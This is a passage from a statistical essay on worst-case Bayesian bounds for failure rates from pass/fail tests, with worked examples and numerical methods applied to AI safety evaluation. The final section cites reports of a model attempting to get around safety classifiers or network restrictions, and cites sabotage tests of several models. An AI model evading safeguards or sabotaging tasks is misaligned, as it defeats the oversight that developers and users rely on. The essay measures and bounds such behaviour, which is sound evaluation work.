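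These theorems do not apply directly to pass/fail counts, because they need observations so precise that the probability of landing near any particular one is close to zero under every version of the model. A pass cannot be measured more finely, and its probability is always 1 − θ. Once θ is fixed, the binomial formula determines the probability of every possible count, so the opponent cannot make a test with no failures unlikely for good systems and likely for bad ones. The posterior mean after such a test therefore never exceeds μ. Owhadi and colleagues state that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

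A small change to the prior confirms this in the running example. The Beta(1, 99) prior gives a posterior mean of 0.50% after 100 clean trials. Moving one-thousandth of the prior's probability to any single failure rate changes that mean by at most about 0.001 percentage points.

Robustness to small changes in the prior does not protect an evaluator who allows large ones. The set of all priors with a mean of 1% is far wider than a small neighbourhood of Beta(1, 99), and it produces the range of nearly 0% to 100% after a single failure even though each trial has only two outcomes. This resembles brittleness because in both cases the worst-case priors make the observed data almost impossible. For pass/fail trials, though, the evaluator can remove the problem by limiting Γ, while in the continuous case no finite list of averages is generally enough.

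The scoring method can therefore matter. The test comes much closer to the setting of these theorems if a grader scores each answer's harm on a continuous scale and the evaluator treats the whole distribution of scores as unknown. Recording each answer as a pass or a failure, or on a few fixed grades, keeps the number of outcomes finite.

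## Probability statements in place of moments

Under a cap on the prior mean, clean trials never lower the largest possible posterior mean. Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as reactor protection systems, often express their prior knowledge as a probability statement instead. An assessor might state a 90% probability that the software's chance of failure per demand is at most 1 in 10,000, without specifying the prior's mean or variance. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in 2011, updates every prior that fits such statements and reports the worst resulting posterior value.

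### The optimisation problem

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for pass/fail trials and any number of intervals. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals I₁, …, I_k and gives each one a probability p₁, …, p_k. Γ contains every prior that gives the intervals these probabilities. After n clean trials, the worst posterior mean is

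M = max over π in Γ of E_π[θ(1 − θ)^n] / E_π[(1 − θ)^n].

The problem is to find the smallest posterior probability that the next m trials all pass. When m = 1, this probability is one minus the posterior mean failure rate, so minimizing it is the same as maximizing that mean.

They first prove that, for any prior in Γ, we can pick one point in each interval, put the interval's whole probability there, and get the same posterior value. This reduces the search over all priors to a search over k numbers, one for each interval.

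A short argument shows where those points lie in the worst case. A prior has a posterior mean of at most M exactly when the average of

h(θ) = (θ − M)(1 − θ)^n

is at most zero. The opponent makes this average as large as possible by moving each interval's probability to the point of that interval where h is highest. Differentiating shows that h rises until

y* = (1 + nM)/(n + 1)

and falls afterwards. An interval that lies below y* therefore has its probability at its upper end, an interval above y* has it at its lower end, and the interval that contains y* has it at y* itself. M is the value that makes the resulting average of h exactly zero. This is Salako and Muhammad's clean-sheet result for m = 1. They call y* an "attractor", because every interval's probability moves as close to it as the interval allows.

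### A 90% belief and 100 clean trials

Suppose the evaluator believes with 90% probability that θ is at most 0.01%, and has no view about how the other 10% spreads over higher rates. There are two intervals. The 90% goes to the upper end of the first, 0.01%, and the 10% goes to y*. After 100 clean trials, M solves

0.9 · (M − 0.0001) · 0.9999^100 = 0.1 · (y* − M) · (1 − y*)^100.

The solution is M = 0.049%, with y* at 1.04%.

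The opponent faces a trade-off in placing the 10%, because faulty systems with a higher failure rate raise the posterior mean more if they pass the test but are less likely to pass. At a rate of 10%, they have a 0.003% chance of completing 100 clean trials, and the posterior mean would be 0.01%. At 0.1%, they usually pass but add little to the mean, which would be 0.018%. The mean is highest at a rate of about 1 in 100, where they still pass 35% of the time. These systems then make up 3.8% of the posterior and contribute four-fifths of its mean.

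For more than a few trials, a good approximation is

M ≈ 0.0001 + 0.039/n.

The part of M above 0.01% shrinks as 1/n, because in a longer test the most damaging failure rate that can still pass is close to 1/n. M never falls below 0.01%, because the evaluator has not said that any lower rate is likely. The table compares this result with the one for the cap on the mean in the running example.

| Clean trials | Largest posterior mean if the prior mean is at most 1% | Largest posterior mean if θ is at most 0.01% with 90% probability |
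|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.38% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 0.049% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 0.014% |
| 10,000 | 1.00% | 0.010% |

Before any trials, the probability statement is the weaker of the two because it allows 10% of systems to fail every time, but by the fourth trial without a failure it gives the lower figure.

### Why clean trials count under one constraint and not the other

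The cap on the mean prevents learning because it allows the prior in which every system fails exactly 1% of the time. The 90% statement excludes that prior and any other in which all systems share a single failure rate above 0.01%. Every remaining prior has a large group of good systems, which nearly always pass 100 trials, and any bad systems pass less often. Each clean trial therefore moves probability towards the good group.

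Adding the 1% cap on the mean changes nothing here, because the worst prior after 100 trials has a mean of only 0.11%. If the mean must be exactly 1%, the opponent needs a third point. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints*, show that k interval probabilities and q fixed averages never require more than k + q points. The third point here is a group of systems that always fail, making up 0.9% of the total. They raise the prior mean to 1%, but the first pass removes them from the posterior. The worst posterior mean falls only from 0.049% to 0.046%.

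Stating probabilities for more intervals narrows the range of possible posterior means. For example, a Beta(1, 99) prior gives a posterior mean of 0.50% after 100 clean trials. If the evaluator states only that θ is at most 1% with 63% probability, as this prior implies, the worst posterior mean is 1.18%. If they state the prior's probability for every interval of width 0.1%, the worst posterior mean is below 0.6%. The 2026 paper proves that under mild conditions the worst and best posterior values both converge to the ordinary Bayesian answer as the intervals shrink.

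Specifying probabilities for only a few intervals, and leaving the rest of the prior open, can greatly increase the number of trials needed. In one comparison in Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper, an assessor wants a 99% posterior probability that the next 46 demands all succeed. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 failure-free trials. An assessor who states only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, needs 46,861.

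### After a failure

If the evaluator has stated only one probability, a single failure undoes most of this progress. The opponent can put the 90% on systems that never fail, which the failure rules out, and the 10% on systems that almost always fail. The largest posterior mean then approaches 100%, as it did when only the prior mean was known, and no number of later clean trials reduces it.

Salako and Muhammad anticipate the complaint that this result is absurdly cautious, and call it "misguided". They think the result shows how little the assessor has claimed. To avoid the result, the assessor needs at least three intervals and evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

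Suppose the evaluator splits the 90% into a 10% probability that θ is at most 1 in a million and an 80% probability that it lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. After one failure in 100 trials, the largest posterior mean is 6.1%. That mean is still above 4.66%, the exact 95% upper bound for one failure. The opponent achieves it by putting the 80% at 1 in a million, where a failure is least likely within that range, and the remaining 10% at a failure rate of about 7%. The evaluator's initial 90% confidence in a rate below 0.01% doesn't prevent this, because systems with such low rates would rarely fail in 100 trials.

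### Conservative for which claim?

As with certification, the worst prior depends on the question. The next table varies only the question, with the same 90% belief and 100 clean trials.

| Question | Where the worst prior puts the 10% | Worst posterior value |
|---|---|---|
| Will the next trial fail? | 1.04% | 0.049% |
| Will any of the next 10,000 trials fail? | 0.057% | 67% |
| Is θ above 0.1%? | Just above 0.1% | 9.2% |

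An evaluator who used the first prior to answer the third question would report a probability of 3.8% instead of 9.2%. Salako and Muhammad therefore call their method's conservatism "relative, not absolute". Whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim, the data, the stated beliefs and the statistical model.

The worst-case confidence can also depend on how much detail the data contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a driving monitor that can fail in two ways, by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the monitor has never failed, recording the two kinds of failure together doesn't affect the result. After a failure, the distinction can matter a great deal. In one scenario, the monitor completes about 900 billion classifications without a failure and then fails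 once. An assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred needs about 10 trillion further successes to regain 95% confidence, while one whose calculation ignores the kind needs roughly a thousandth as many. Both assessors use the worst prior available to them, but the one with less information reaches the more optimistic conclusion. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst case for every possible split of the failures between the two kinds and reporting the lowest confidence.

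The method belongs with the after-data worst cases, because the opponent chooses a prior once the result is known. After 1,000 clean trials, for instance, the worst prior moves the 10% from 1.04% down to 0.11%. The 2025 paper describes the method as a special case of conditional Gamma-maximin choice, which is conditional Gamma-minimax with gains in place of losses. The gain from accepting the software is the probability that it handles the next m demands. The gain from rejecting it is fixed at the lowest such probability the assessor would tolerate. The assessor accepts the software if the worst-case posterior expectation of the gain from accepting is at least as large as the fixed gain from rejecting.

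Reporting the worst posterior mean is therefore a way to test a decision. An evaluator who wants a single estimate under squared error would report a lower number. With the 90% belief and 100 clean trials, the posterior mean can be anywhere from zero to 0.049%, and the regret version of the after-data rule gives the midpoint, 0.025%.

### If the trials are not independent

All these figures assume that one trial's outcome does not affect another's. In Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the assessor is allowed to doubt this. The paper uses a model by Klotz with a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure is followed immediately by another failure. If λ equals θ, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures tend to come in runs, and so do passes. A clean sheet then has probability

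(1 − θ) · (1 − (1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ))^(n − 1).

At λ = 1 every trial has the same outcome as the first, so the formula gives 1 − θ however long the test is. A system with a failure rate slightly above 1 in 10,000 can pass a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

Salako and Zhao gave three hypothetical assessors different Beta priors, each with a mean of 1 in 10,000. Each assessor also had a 5% belief in positive correlation and a 5% belief in negative correlation. As clean trials accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 rose at first, almost as fast as under independence, then fell towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this fall eventually happens under any such prior if the belief in positive correlation is above zero.

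The same pattern appears with the 90% belief in a rate of at most 0.01%. The table adds a 1% belief in positive correlation. The opponent assigns that 1% probability to systems with λ = 1 and a rate just above 0.1%.

| Clean trials | Largest posterior probability that θ is above 0.1%, independent trials | The same, with a 1% belief in positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 5.0% |
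| 10,000 | 0.001% | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | Almost zero | 99.6% |

The doubt hardly matters in a short test but dominates the result in a very long one. A good system with a failure rate of 0.01% has only a 0.005% chance of passing 100,000 independent trials, while a bad system whose trials are perfectly correlated passes them all 99.9% of the time. The good systems the evaluator had in mind are therefore a poor explanation for such a long clean record.

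A second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that a slight doubt about independence can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. After 100,000 trials without a failure, an assessor who assumed independence could be 99% confident that the failure rate was below 0.0047%. For an assessor who gave positive correlation a probability of only 0.35%, the 99% bound was about 10%, more than a thousand times higher. Belief in negative correlation made no noticeable difference, because trials that tend to alternate between passing and failing would not produce a failure-free run.

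Two things can prevent the collapse. One is a belief that the system may have no faults, because a fault-free system would pass any number of trials. If the 90% belief were in a rate of exactly zero, the last entry in the table would be 1.1% instead of 99.6%. Salako and Zhao consider such a belief possible for simple nuclear protection software but not for self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning. The other is a few failures. A record with both passes and failures rules out perfect correlation, so if the assessor's initial beliefs are strong enough, a long enough run of later successes can bring confidence close to certainty.

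Ordinary problems could produce even perfect correlation. The paper's examples include test cases that are all unrepresentatively easy and a checking procedure that misses failures. Either could affect tests of language models, where many prompts may come from one template and one grader may judge them all. More trials of the same kind would not expose the problem, so the evaluator has to check the grader and vary the tests.

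### The 90% carries most of the conclusion

The most obvious objection to the worked example is that the evaluator supplied the answer, namely that θ is at most 0.01%. The 100 clean trials are far too few to test that statement, because they are evidence only against much higher rates. In the worst case, the good systems all fail at 0.01% and the others only slightly more often. Both groups then pass almost equally often, so the statement's posterior probability stays at about 90%.

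The result also moves with the stated probability, roughly in proportion to the odds against the belief.

| Prior probability that θ is at most 0.01% | Worst posterior mean after 100 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29% |
| 80% | 0.094% |
| 90% | 0.049% |
| 95% | 0.029% |
| 99% | 0.014% |

An evaluator with no such belief gets a worst-case posterior mean of 100%, however many clean trials there are. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the stated beliefs strongly influence the result when reliability targets are very demanding, and that assessors still lack a settled way to turn varied evidence into such beliefs.

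Their paper on driving software describes how assessors defend a figure like 90%. The assessors take the target from the system's safety requirements, then separately judge how confident they are that the developers have met it. To judge this, they consult experts through a formal procedure. The experts review independent test results, checks on robustness, the quality of the development process and the record of comparable systems. They might then say how surprised they would be by particular patterns of failure, and the assessor turns their answers into probabilities. A large risk study of US nuclear plants used formal elicitation where data were scarce. Such procedures aim to make the judgement transparent and repeatable, but they do not uncover a correct value. If several values are defensible, the assessor should check whether the conclusion holds for all of them. An evaluator who could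 defend any confidence from 80% to 95% would report a worst posterior mean between 0.029% and 0.094%.

This kind of confidence may be hard to reach for advanced AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, using cyber misuse as its example. It warns that the probability of the overall claim could fall towards zero in a realistic case. The developer can then either make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more confidence.

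Which prior belief gives the better worst-case result depends on whether the evaluator wants the mean failure rate or the probability that the rate exceeds a threshold. Suppose the evaluator replaces a 90% belief that the rate is at most 0.01% with a 99% belief that it is at most 0.1%. After 100 trials without a failure, the worst-case posterior mean roughly doubles, from 0.049% to 0.10%, but the worst-case posterior probability of a rate above 0.1% falls from 9.2% to 1%.

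## Computing Gamma-minimax rules numerically

Most of the exact rules so far rely on the risk under squared error being quadratic in θ, so that one or two moments of the prior determine the Bayes risk. An evaluator who combines a cap on the prior mean with a 90% probability statement, or who uses an asymmetric loss, usually has no formula and must compute the rule numerically. The standard approach is to restrict θ to a finite grid, solve the game between evaluator and opponent on that grid, and then check whether the opponent could raise the Bayes risk by using rates between the grid points.

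### The worst prior for a fixed rule

Fix a rule δ and a grid of failure rates θ₁, …, θ_J. A prior on the grid is a list of weights w₁, …, w_J, and the opponent's problem is to

maximise Σ w_j · R(θ_j, δ)

subject to w_j ≥ 0, Σ w_j = 1, and Σ w_j · Φ_i(θ_j) ≤ c_i for each moment constraint i.

The objective and constraints are linear in the weights, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of rates. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) turns moment bounds into linear inequalities in the same way when it computes worst-case distributions for tests.

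*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification on moment class using Canonical Moments* (Stenger, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) uses a theorem that Winkler proved in 1988. With k moment constraints, the worst prior needs at most k + 1 points. If the constraints fix the first k moments exactly, choosing k + 1 points also determines their weights.

A grid of three rates, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the prior mean is at most 1%, and the evaluator starts with the observed share x/100 from 100 trials. Its risk θ(1 − θ)/100 is 0.000010, 0.000099 and 0.000900 at the three rates. With one constraint, the opponent needs at most two rates, which leaves two serious candidates:

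- All the weight on 1% gives a Bayes risk of 0.000099.
- A mixture of 0.1% and 10% has a mean of 1% if the weights are 10/11 and 1/11. Its Bayes risk is (10/11) · 0.000010 + (1/11) · 0.000900 = 0.000091.

The worst prior for this rule therefore puts every system at 1%.

### Why the players cannot simply take turns

Alternating best responses never converge on the three-rate grid. In this procedure, the evaluator responds with the best rule against that prior, the opponent responds to the new rule, and the two keep taking turns.

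| Evaluator's rule | Opponent's worst prior | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share, x/100 | All systems at 1% | 0.000099 |
| Always report 1% | 10/11 at 0.1%, 1/11 at 10% | 0.00081 |
| Report close to 0.1% after no failures or one, 0.45% after two, 8.0% after three, close to 10% after more | All systems at 1% | 0.00051 |

The best response to the last prior is again to report 1% every time, so the second and third rows repeat forever. Both rules in the cycle are worse than reporting the observed share, because each is tailored to a single prior and the opponent then switches away from it.

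Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, fixes this by making each player respond to the average of the other's past moves. In the example, the opponent keeps switching between the same two priors but chooses the mixture in about 55% of rounds in the long run. The averaged prior settles at about 50% on a rate of 0.1%, 45% on 1% and 5% on 10%. The best rule against it estimates 0.34% after no failures and 0.81% after one, and its Bayes risk is about 0.000030. This rule's risks at the three rates lie on a straight line, so the opponent's two priors do equally well against it, and the rule and the averaged prior form a saddle point. The least favourable prior can use three rates despite there being only one constraint because Winkler's limit of k + 1 applies to the worst prior for a fixed rule, not to the prior at the saddle point.

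Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges when both players have finitely many options. Qiu and Luedtke extend the proof to infinitely many estimation rules, provided the rules chosen during play stay within a compact set. Each round also gives bounds on the Gamma-minimax risk for the grid. The smallest Bayes risk against the averaged prior is a lower bound, and the largest Bayes risk of the averaged strategy is an upper bound. Under squared error, the evaluator can average the rules' estimates instead of choosing a rule at random, because averaging never has a larger expected loss.

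Certification is less convenient because the evaluator must either certify a system or decline to, with no option in between. The computed solution may then be to certify with a probability of, say, 40%. *Approximate Least-Favorable Distributions and Nearly Optimal Tests via Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2025) encounters the same difficulty with statistical tests and offers an alternative, the single test that corresponds to the averaged output of its algorithm.

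### One convex program for a single failure rate

With a single failure rate, an evaluator can avoid rounds of play altogether. The straight-line check used earlier bounds the Bayes risk by α + βμ whenever the line α + βθ lies on or above the rule's risk. We can therefore choose the line and the rule together:

minimise α + βμ over α, β ≥ 0 and δ(0), …, δ(n)

subject to Σ P(x | θ_j) · (δ(x) − θ_j)² ≤ α + βθ_j for every rate θ_j on the grid,

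where the sum runs over x from 0 to n. This is a convex program, so any local minimum is the global one. For 100 trials it has 103 unknowns. Each further moment constraint adds one unknown, and the evaluator can check the code against the closed-form rule (x + 0.1)/110. The asymmetric loss with α = 1.5 also fits, because it becomes convex if the program solves for 1/√δ(x) in place of δ(x).

In *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments*, Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) show that this kind of calculation is practical. They estimate the average effect of a treatment. This problem has two unknown parameters, and its data also reduce to a count between 0 and n. They use convex optimisation to compute the minimax rule, which uses no prior knowledge, for n up to a few hundred. A neural network would add nothing to a problem of this size.

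The alternative is to search for the least favourable prior and take its Bayes rule. Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, do this for a normal distribution whose mean lies between −m and m. They give a grid size and a number of iterations that control the errors from restricting the prior to a grid and from stopping the search early. For m = 3 and the accuracy they chose, this guarantee requires 1,301 grid points and about 2.3 million iterations, which took around two hours on a personal computer. The resulting rule had a worst-case risk about 14% below that of the best linear rule. When they stopped the search after 15 minutes, the improvement was almost 6%.

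### Growing the grid and knowing when to stop

A rule computed on a grid can have a low worst-case Bayes risk there but perform very badly under priors the grid excludes. The three-rate rule above has a worst Bayes risk of 0.000030 on its own grid, but its estimates never exceed 10%. If 99% of systems never fail and 1% always do, its Bayes risk is 0.0081, which is 270 times the grid figure and about 100 times the true Gamma-minimax value of 0.000082.

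Fandom Noubiap and Seidel designed their 2001 algorithm to address this danger. They describe a decision rule by two quantities, k and y, which in certification would be the number of trials and the number of failures the evaluator allows. The algorithm works through a sequence of grids, each containing the one before, and uses linear programs to find the worst prior on each.

The algorithm's elimination step works because adding grid points never lowers a rule's worst Bayes risk. On the first, coarse grid, the algorithm finds the best y for every k and records the resulting worst-case risk. On the next grid, it first recomputes this risk only for the k that had the lowest value. It then skips any other k whose old risk is at least as large as this new risk, since that k cannot do better on the finer grid. The algorithm keeps the old risk as a lower bound and can reconsider a skipped k on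 a later grid if the best k's risk rises.

The convergence test has two stages. When the worst-case risk barely changes from one grid to the next, the algorithm calculates the candidate's worst Bayes risk over all parameter values, not just those on the grid. The lowest achievable worst-case risk lies between the grid figure and this one, so if the two are within ε of each other, the candidate is within ε of optimal. For the three-rate rule, the two figures are 0.000030 and 0.0081, so the search would continue.

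To calculate the second figure, the algorithm searches for the lowest line that stays on or above the rule's risk at every rate. It fits the line to the grid points, finds the rate where the risk exceeds the line by the most, adds that rate to the grid, and repeats. In the example, it would first add a rate of 100%, where the risk is 0.81 and the line is at 0.002.

Fandom Noubiap and Seidel tried the algorithm on the design of dose-response experiments, where the median effective dose and the slope of the response are both unknown. Fourteen subjects could be divided symmetrically among equally spaced doses in 127 ways. The first grid had 140 × 140 points and the second had 280 × 280, but the algorithm usually had to consider only one or three of the 127 divisions on the second grid. When the prior variances of both unknowns were at most 0.1, the best design assigned seven subjects to each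 of two doses. When the slope's variance could be as high as 1, the best design spread the subjects over ten doses. In sampling inspection of finite batches, elimination reduced the computing time for some kinds of prior knowledge from several hours to a few minutes.

The final test requires a compact (closed and bounded) parameter space. Failure rates always meet this condition because they lie between 0 and 1.

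### When the unknown is more than one rate

Qiu and Luedtke designed their method for problems in which the unknown is a whole probability distribution, such as the frequencies of an unknown number of categories, so each grid point is a complete distribution. The method uses the same outer loop of growing grids, but it represents the rule as a function with adjustable coefficients instead of a list of n + 1 estimates.

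On each grid, a linear program finds the worst prior for the current rule, and the algorithm then takes a small gradient step in the coefficients to reduce the Bayes risk under that prior. A variant that needs less computation, gradient descent-ascent, also updates the prior in small steps. Aradillas Fernández, Blanchet and colleagues (2024), in *ϵ-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems via the Hedge Algorithm*, warn that descent-ascent methods may stop at a local solution whose worst-case risk is not close to the minimum. Qiu and Luedtke's guarantee for their gradient method is also local. They reserve fictitious play for problems where gradients are unavailable, because it requires a full optimisation in every round.

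The rule is a small neural network with existing estimators connected directly to its output. The network reproduces those estimators at the start of training, so even an imperfect search should improve on a sensible starting point.

Distributions added to the grid at random would rarely include one under which the current rule has high risk. Qiu and Luedtke therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that they set up to visit distributions more often when the rule's risk is high and the distributions agree with the prior knowledge.

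Qiu and Luedtke prove that the worst-case risk on the grids rises to the true Gamma-minimax value if the sequence of computed rules has a limit point, the risk changes continuously with the rule there, and priors on the grids can approximate the priors in Γ while still satisfying the constraints. The theorem assumes an exact solution on each grid, which a neural network does not guarantee. Their stopping rule is weaker than Fandom Noubiap and Seidel's because it compares only successive grids. As they acknowledge, if the new grid points barely raise the worst-case risk, the algorithm stops even when the rule is far from optimal.

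### How much the prior knowledge helped

Qiu and Luedtke tested the method on two problems using a survey of a regional flora with 1,088 observations in 188 categories. They treated the survey as the true population and drew samples of 100 observations from it. The first problem was to predict how many new categories would appear among the next 200 observations, for which the true average is 48. The second was to estimate the population's entropy (a measure of diversity), which is 4.57.

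Each problem had three levels of prior knowledge. In the prediction problem, the strong level required a prior mean between 45 and 50 and at least 95% of the prior probability between 40 and 55. The weakest level allowed a mean from 35 to 60 and a 95% range from 20 to 75. The table gives the mean squared error for the true population. The benchmark is the better of two existing estimators for prediction and a single existing estimator for entropy.

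| Estimator | Error in predicting new categories | Change from benchmark | Error in estimating entropy | Change from benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing estimator | 146 | | 0.041 | |
| Gamma-minimax, strong knowledge | 22 | −85% | 0.033 | −20% |
| Gamma-minimax, weak knowledge | 56 | −62% | 0.040 | −2% |
| Gamma-minimax, almost no knowledge | 76 | −48% | 0.046 | +12% |

Prior knowledge helped most when the sample contained little information about the quantity being estimated. For example, a sample of 100 contains little information about categories that will first appear in the next 200 observations. Prior knowledge helped less with entropy, because the existing estimator already converged at the best possible rate and left little room for improvement.

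The prediction results probably overstate the method's advantage, because all three ranges were centred close to the true value of 48, so the simulation measured the benefit of correct prior knowledge. Under the worst prior that the algorithm found, the advantage with almost no knowledge was much smaller, an error of 108 against 119. The benefit also shrank with more data. From all 1,088 observations, the three Gamma-minimax rules predicted 51, 53 and 56 new categories among 2,000 more, and the better existing estimator predicted 51.

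Estimating one failure rate from 100 trials is closer to the entropy problem, since knowing the prior mean reduced the worst-case Bayes risk by only 17% compared with using the observed share as the estimate. The extra computation could be worthwhile for predicting how many new kinds of failure will appear after release, which is closer to the problem of unseen categories.

Estimating separate failure rates for several groups of prompts does not necessarily require numerical computation. If the evaluator caps each group's prior mean separately, tests the groups independently and adds up their squared errors, then applying the one-rate rule to each group is Gamma-minimax for all of them together. This is because the groups' least favourable priors can be made independent, so that one group's results reveal nothing about another's failure rate, and no dependence between the groups can raise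 the rule's total risk.

The problem becomes harder when the evaluator's knowledge links the groups, for example through a limit on how much their failure rates differ. With ten groups and 50 possible rates for each, a full grid has about 10^17 points. With 100 trials per group, there are about 10^20 possible results. Neither a full grid nor a list of estimates for every result is feasible, so a sampled grid and a neural network become worthwhile.

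### Numerical traps at rates near zero

An evenly spaced grid is a poor choice for rare failures. With steps of 0.1%, only ten of its 1,000 positive rates are at or below 1%, and none is below 0.1%, where the least favourable prior Beta(0.1, 9.9) puts 66% of its probability. If 200 rates are instead spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in a million to 1, there are about 33 for every factor of ten. The evaluator should add zero to the grid. Without zero, if the lowest rate is 0.1% and the cap on the mean is 0.01%, no prior on the grid satisfies the constraint and the linear program has no solution. Fandom Noubiap and Seidel give a similar example, and also warn that points very close together can make the program unstable.

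Certification adds a jump in the loss at the limit u, and the worst prior places its unsafe systems there, so the grid needs a point immediately above u. For example, with a limit of 0.1%, a cap of 0.05% and 2,302 clean trials, the worst probability of false certification is 5%. If the first grid rate above the limit is 0.15%, the program computes 1.1% instead.

A stopping tolerance that is harmless in one problem can be larger than the Gamma-minimax risk in another. Qiu and Luedtke checked their method on a problem with a prior mean of 30% and a Gamma-minimax risk of 0.012, stopping once the worst-case risk rose by no more than 0.0001 from one grid to the next. In the running example, the Gamma-minimax risk is 0.000082, so the same tolerance could accept a rule with more than twice the optimal risk.

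The Hedge algorithm that Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use has the same sensitivity. It chooses among a fixed menu of I rules, and in each round it reduces the weight of the rules that do badly against the current worst case. It needs 2M² · ln(I)/ε² rounds, where M is an upper limit on the risk and ε is the permitted error. In one of their examples, with 500 rules and an error of 0.1, this meant 7,953 rounds, which took about 30 seconds. With ten rules, M = 1 and an error of 0.00001, the algorithm needs 46 billion rounds. If every rule on the menu has a Bayes risk of at most 0.0025 for every prior in Γ, setting M to 0.0025 reduces this to about 290,000.

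If the algorithm uses the same simulated data to choose the worst prior and to estimate its risk, the estimate tends to be too high, because the algorithm favors priors whose simulated risk is high by chance. Qiu and Luedtke avoid this bias by estimating the risk with a second, independent set of simulations. With a single failure rate, the evaluator can compute the risk without simulation by summing over the n + 1 possible results.

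Long tests can also produce probabilities too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. A system with a 10% failure rate has a probability of about 10^(−458) of passing 10,000 trials, which a standard program rounds to zero. If this happens at every rate with positive prior weight, the posterior mean becomes zero divided by zero. Working with logarithms of the probabilities avoids the problem.

The program's result is most misleading when the worst-case risk is infinite, for example under Itakura–Saito loss when only the prior mean is known. On a grid whose lowest rate is 1 in a million, the program still returns a finite risk and a plausible estimate, but both depend on where the grid starts. The evaluator can detect this by extending the grid downwards several times and checking whether the worst-case risk keeps rising.

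## Where prior bounds come from, and how AI tests depart from the model

The 1% cap on the prior mean has so far been an assumption. An evaluator might defend it with test records of earlier models, published rates for related failures, or expert judgement. Published rates are scarce and measure different things. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Kim and colleagues quote a violation rate of 0.0559% for an OpenAI model on the company's internal safety benchmarks. Neither figure is a rate of sabotage, and the first includes only attempts that the monitoring caught. Records of the behaviour under test are a better basis for the cap, but most of them contain no failures.

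### A bound on the mean from clean records

Suppose J earlier models are independent draws from the same prior as the new model. Take one trial from each. Each of these trials fails with probability μ, the prior mean, so the number of failures is binomial with J trials. If none fails, the exact 95% bound applies with J in place of n:

μ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/J).

Twenty clean models give a bound of 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports the same figure for zero false alarms in 20 components, and adds that the bound is not guaranteed to hold for kinds of component outside the sample.

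Running more trials on the same 20 models does not lower this bound. If 13% of all models always failed, a sample of 20 would include none of them 6% of the time, however thoroughly the evaluator tested each one. A bound of 1% would require 299 earlier models with no failures.

To do better, the evaluator needs a limit b on how often any model could fail, perhaps because developers would notice a model that failed more than 10% of the time and never submit it. The function (1 − θ)^n is convex, so between 0 and b it lies on or below the straight line joining its end values. It follows that a randomly drawn model fails at least once in n trials with probability at least (μ/b) · (1 − (1 − b)^n). If U is the exact upper bound on that probability, computed from the number of models that failed at least once, then

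μ ≤ b · U / (1 − (1 − b)^n).

The table uses 100 trials per model, for which the divisor is almost exactly 1 when b is 10%.

| Earlier models | Bound on the mean, none failed, any rate possible | None failed, no rate above 10% | One model failed, no rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.58% | 0.91% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.16% |

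With 20 clean models and a 10% limit, the cap is 1.39%. After 100 clean trials of the new model, the squared-error rule then gives 0.13%, and the evaluator can certify a limit as low as 2.42% with a 5% error, compared with 2.95% without any records. The cap itself has a 5% error, but this adds little risk. If the true mean is at most 1.39%, the probability of a false certification is at most 5%. If the true mean is higher, 20 clean records had less than a 5% chance of occurring, and an unsafe system would still pass the new test less than 9% of the time, so the chance of clean records followed by a false certification is below 0.5%.

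Clean records are much less useful for limiting the variance. If the mean is 1%, the probability that 20 models each pass 100 trials is below 1 in a million under the Beta(1, 99) prior, 0.7% under Beta(0.1, 9.9), and 82% if 1% of models always fail and the rest never do. So an evaluator with only clean records cannot easily defend a mean of 1% together with a small standard deviation, the combination that raised the estimate after a clean sheet.

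The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests support only a weak bound on the prior mean. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in four models, which gives an upper bound of 52.7%. Because the range up to this bound includes one half, the ordinary minimax rule applies to a fifth model and gives an estimate of 4.5% after 100 clean trials. Assuming that no model sabotages more than 10% of tasks lowers the bound to about 5.3% and the estimate to 0.48%, provided each of the four models had at least 50 effectively independent trials. But three of the four are Claude models from one company. If each developer counts as a single draw, J is 2 and the bound without the 10% assumption rises to 77.6%.

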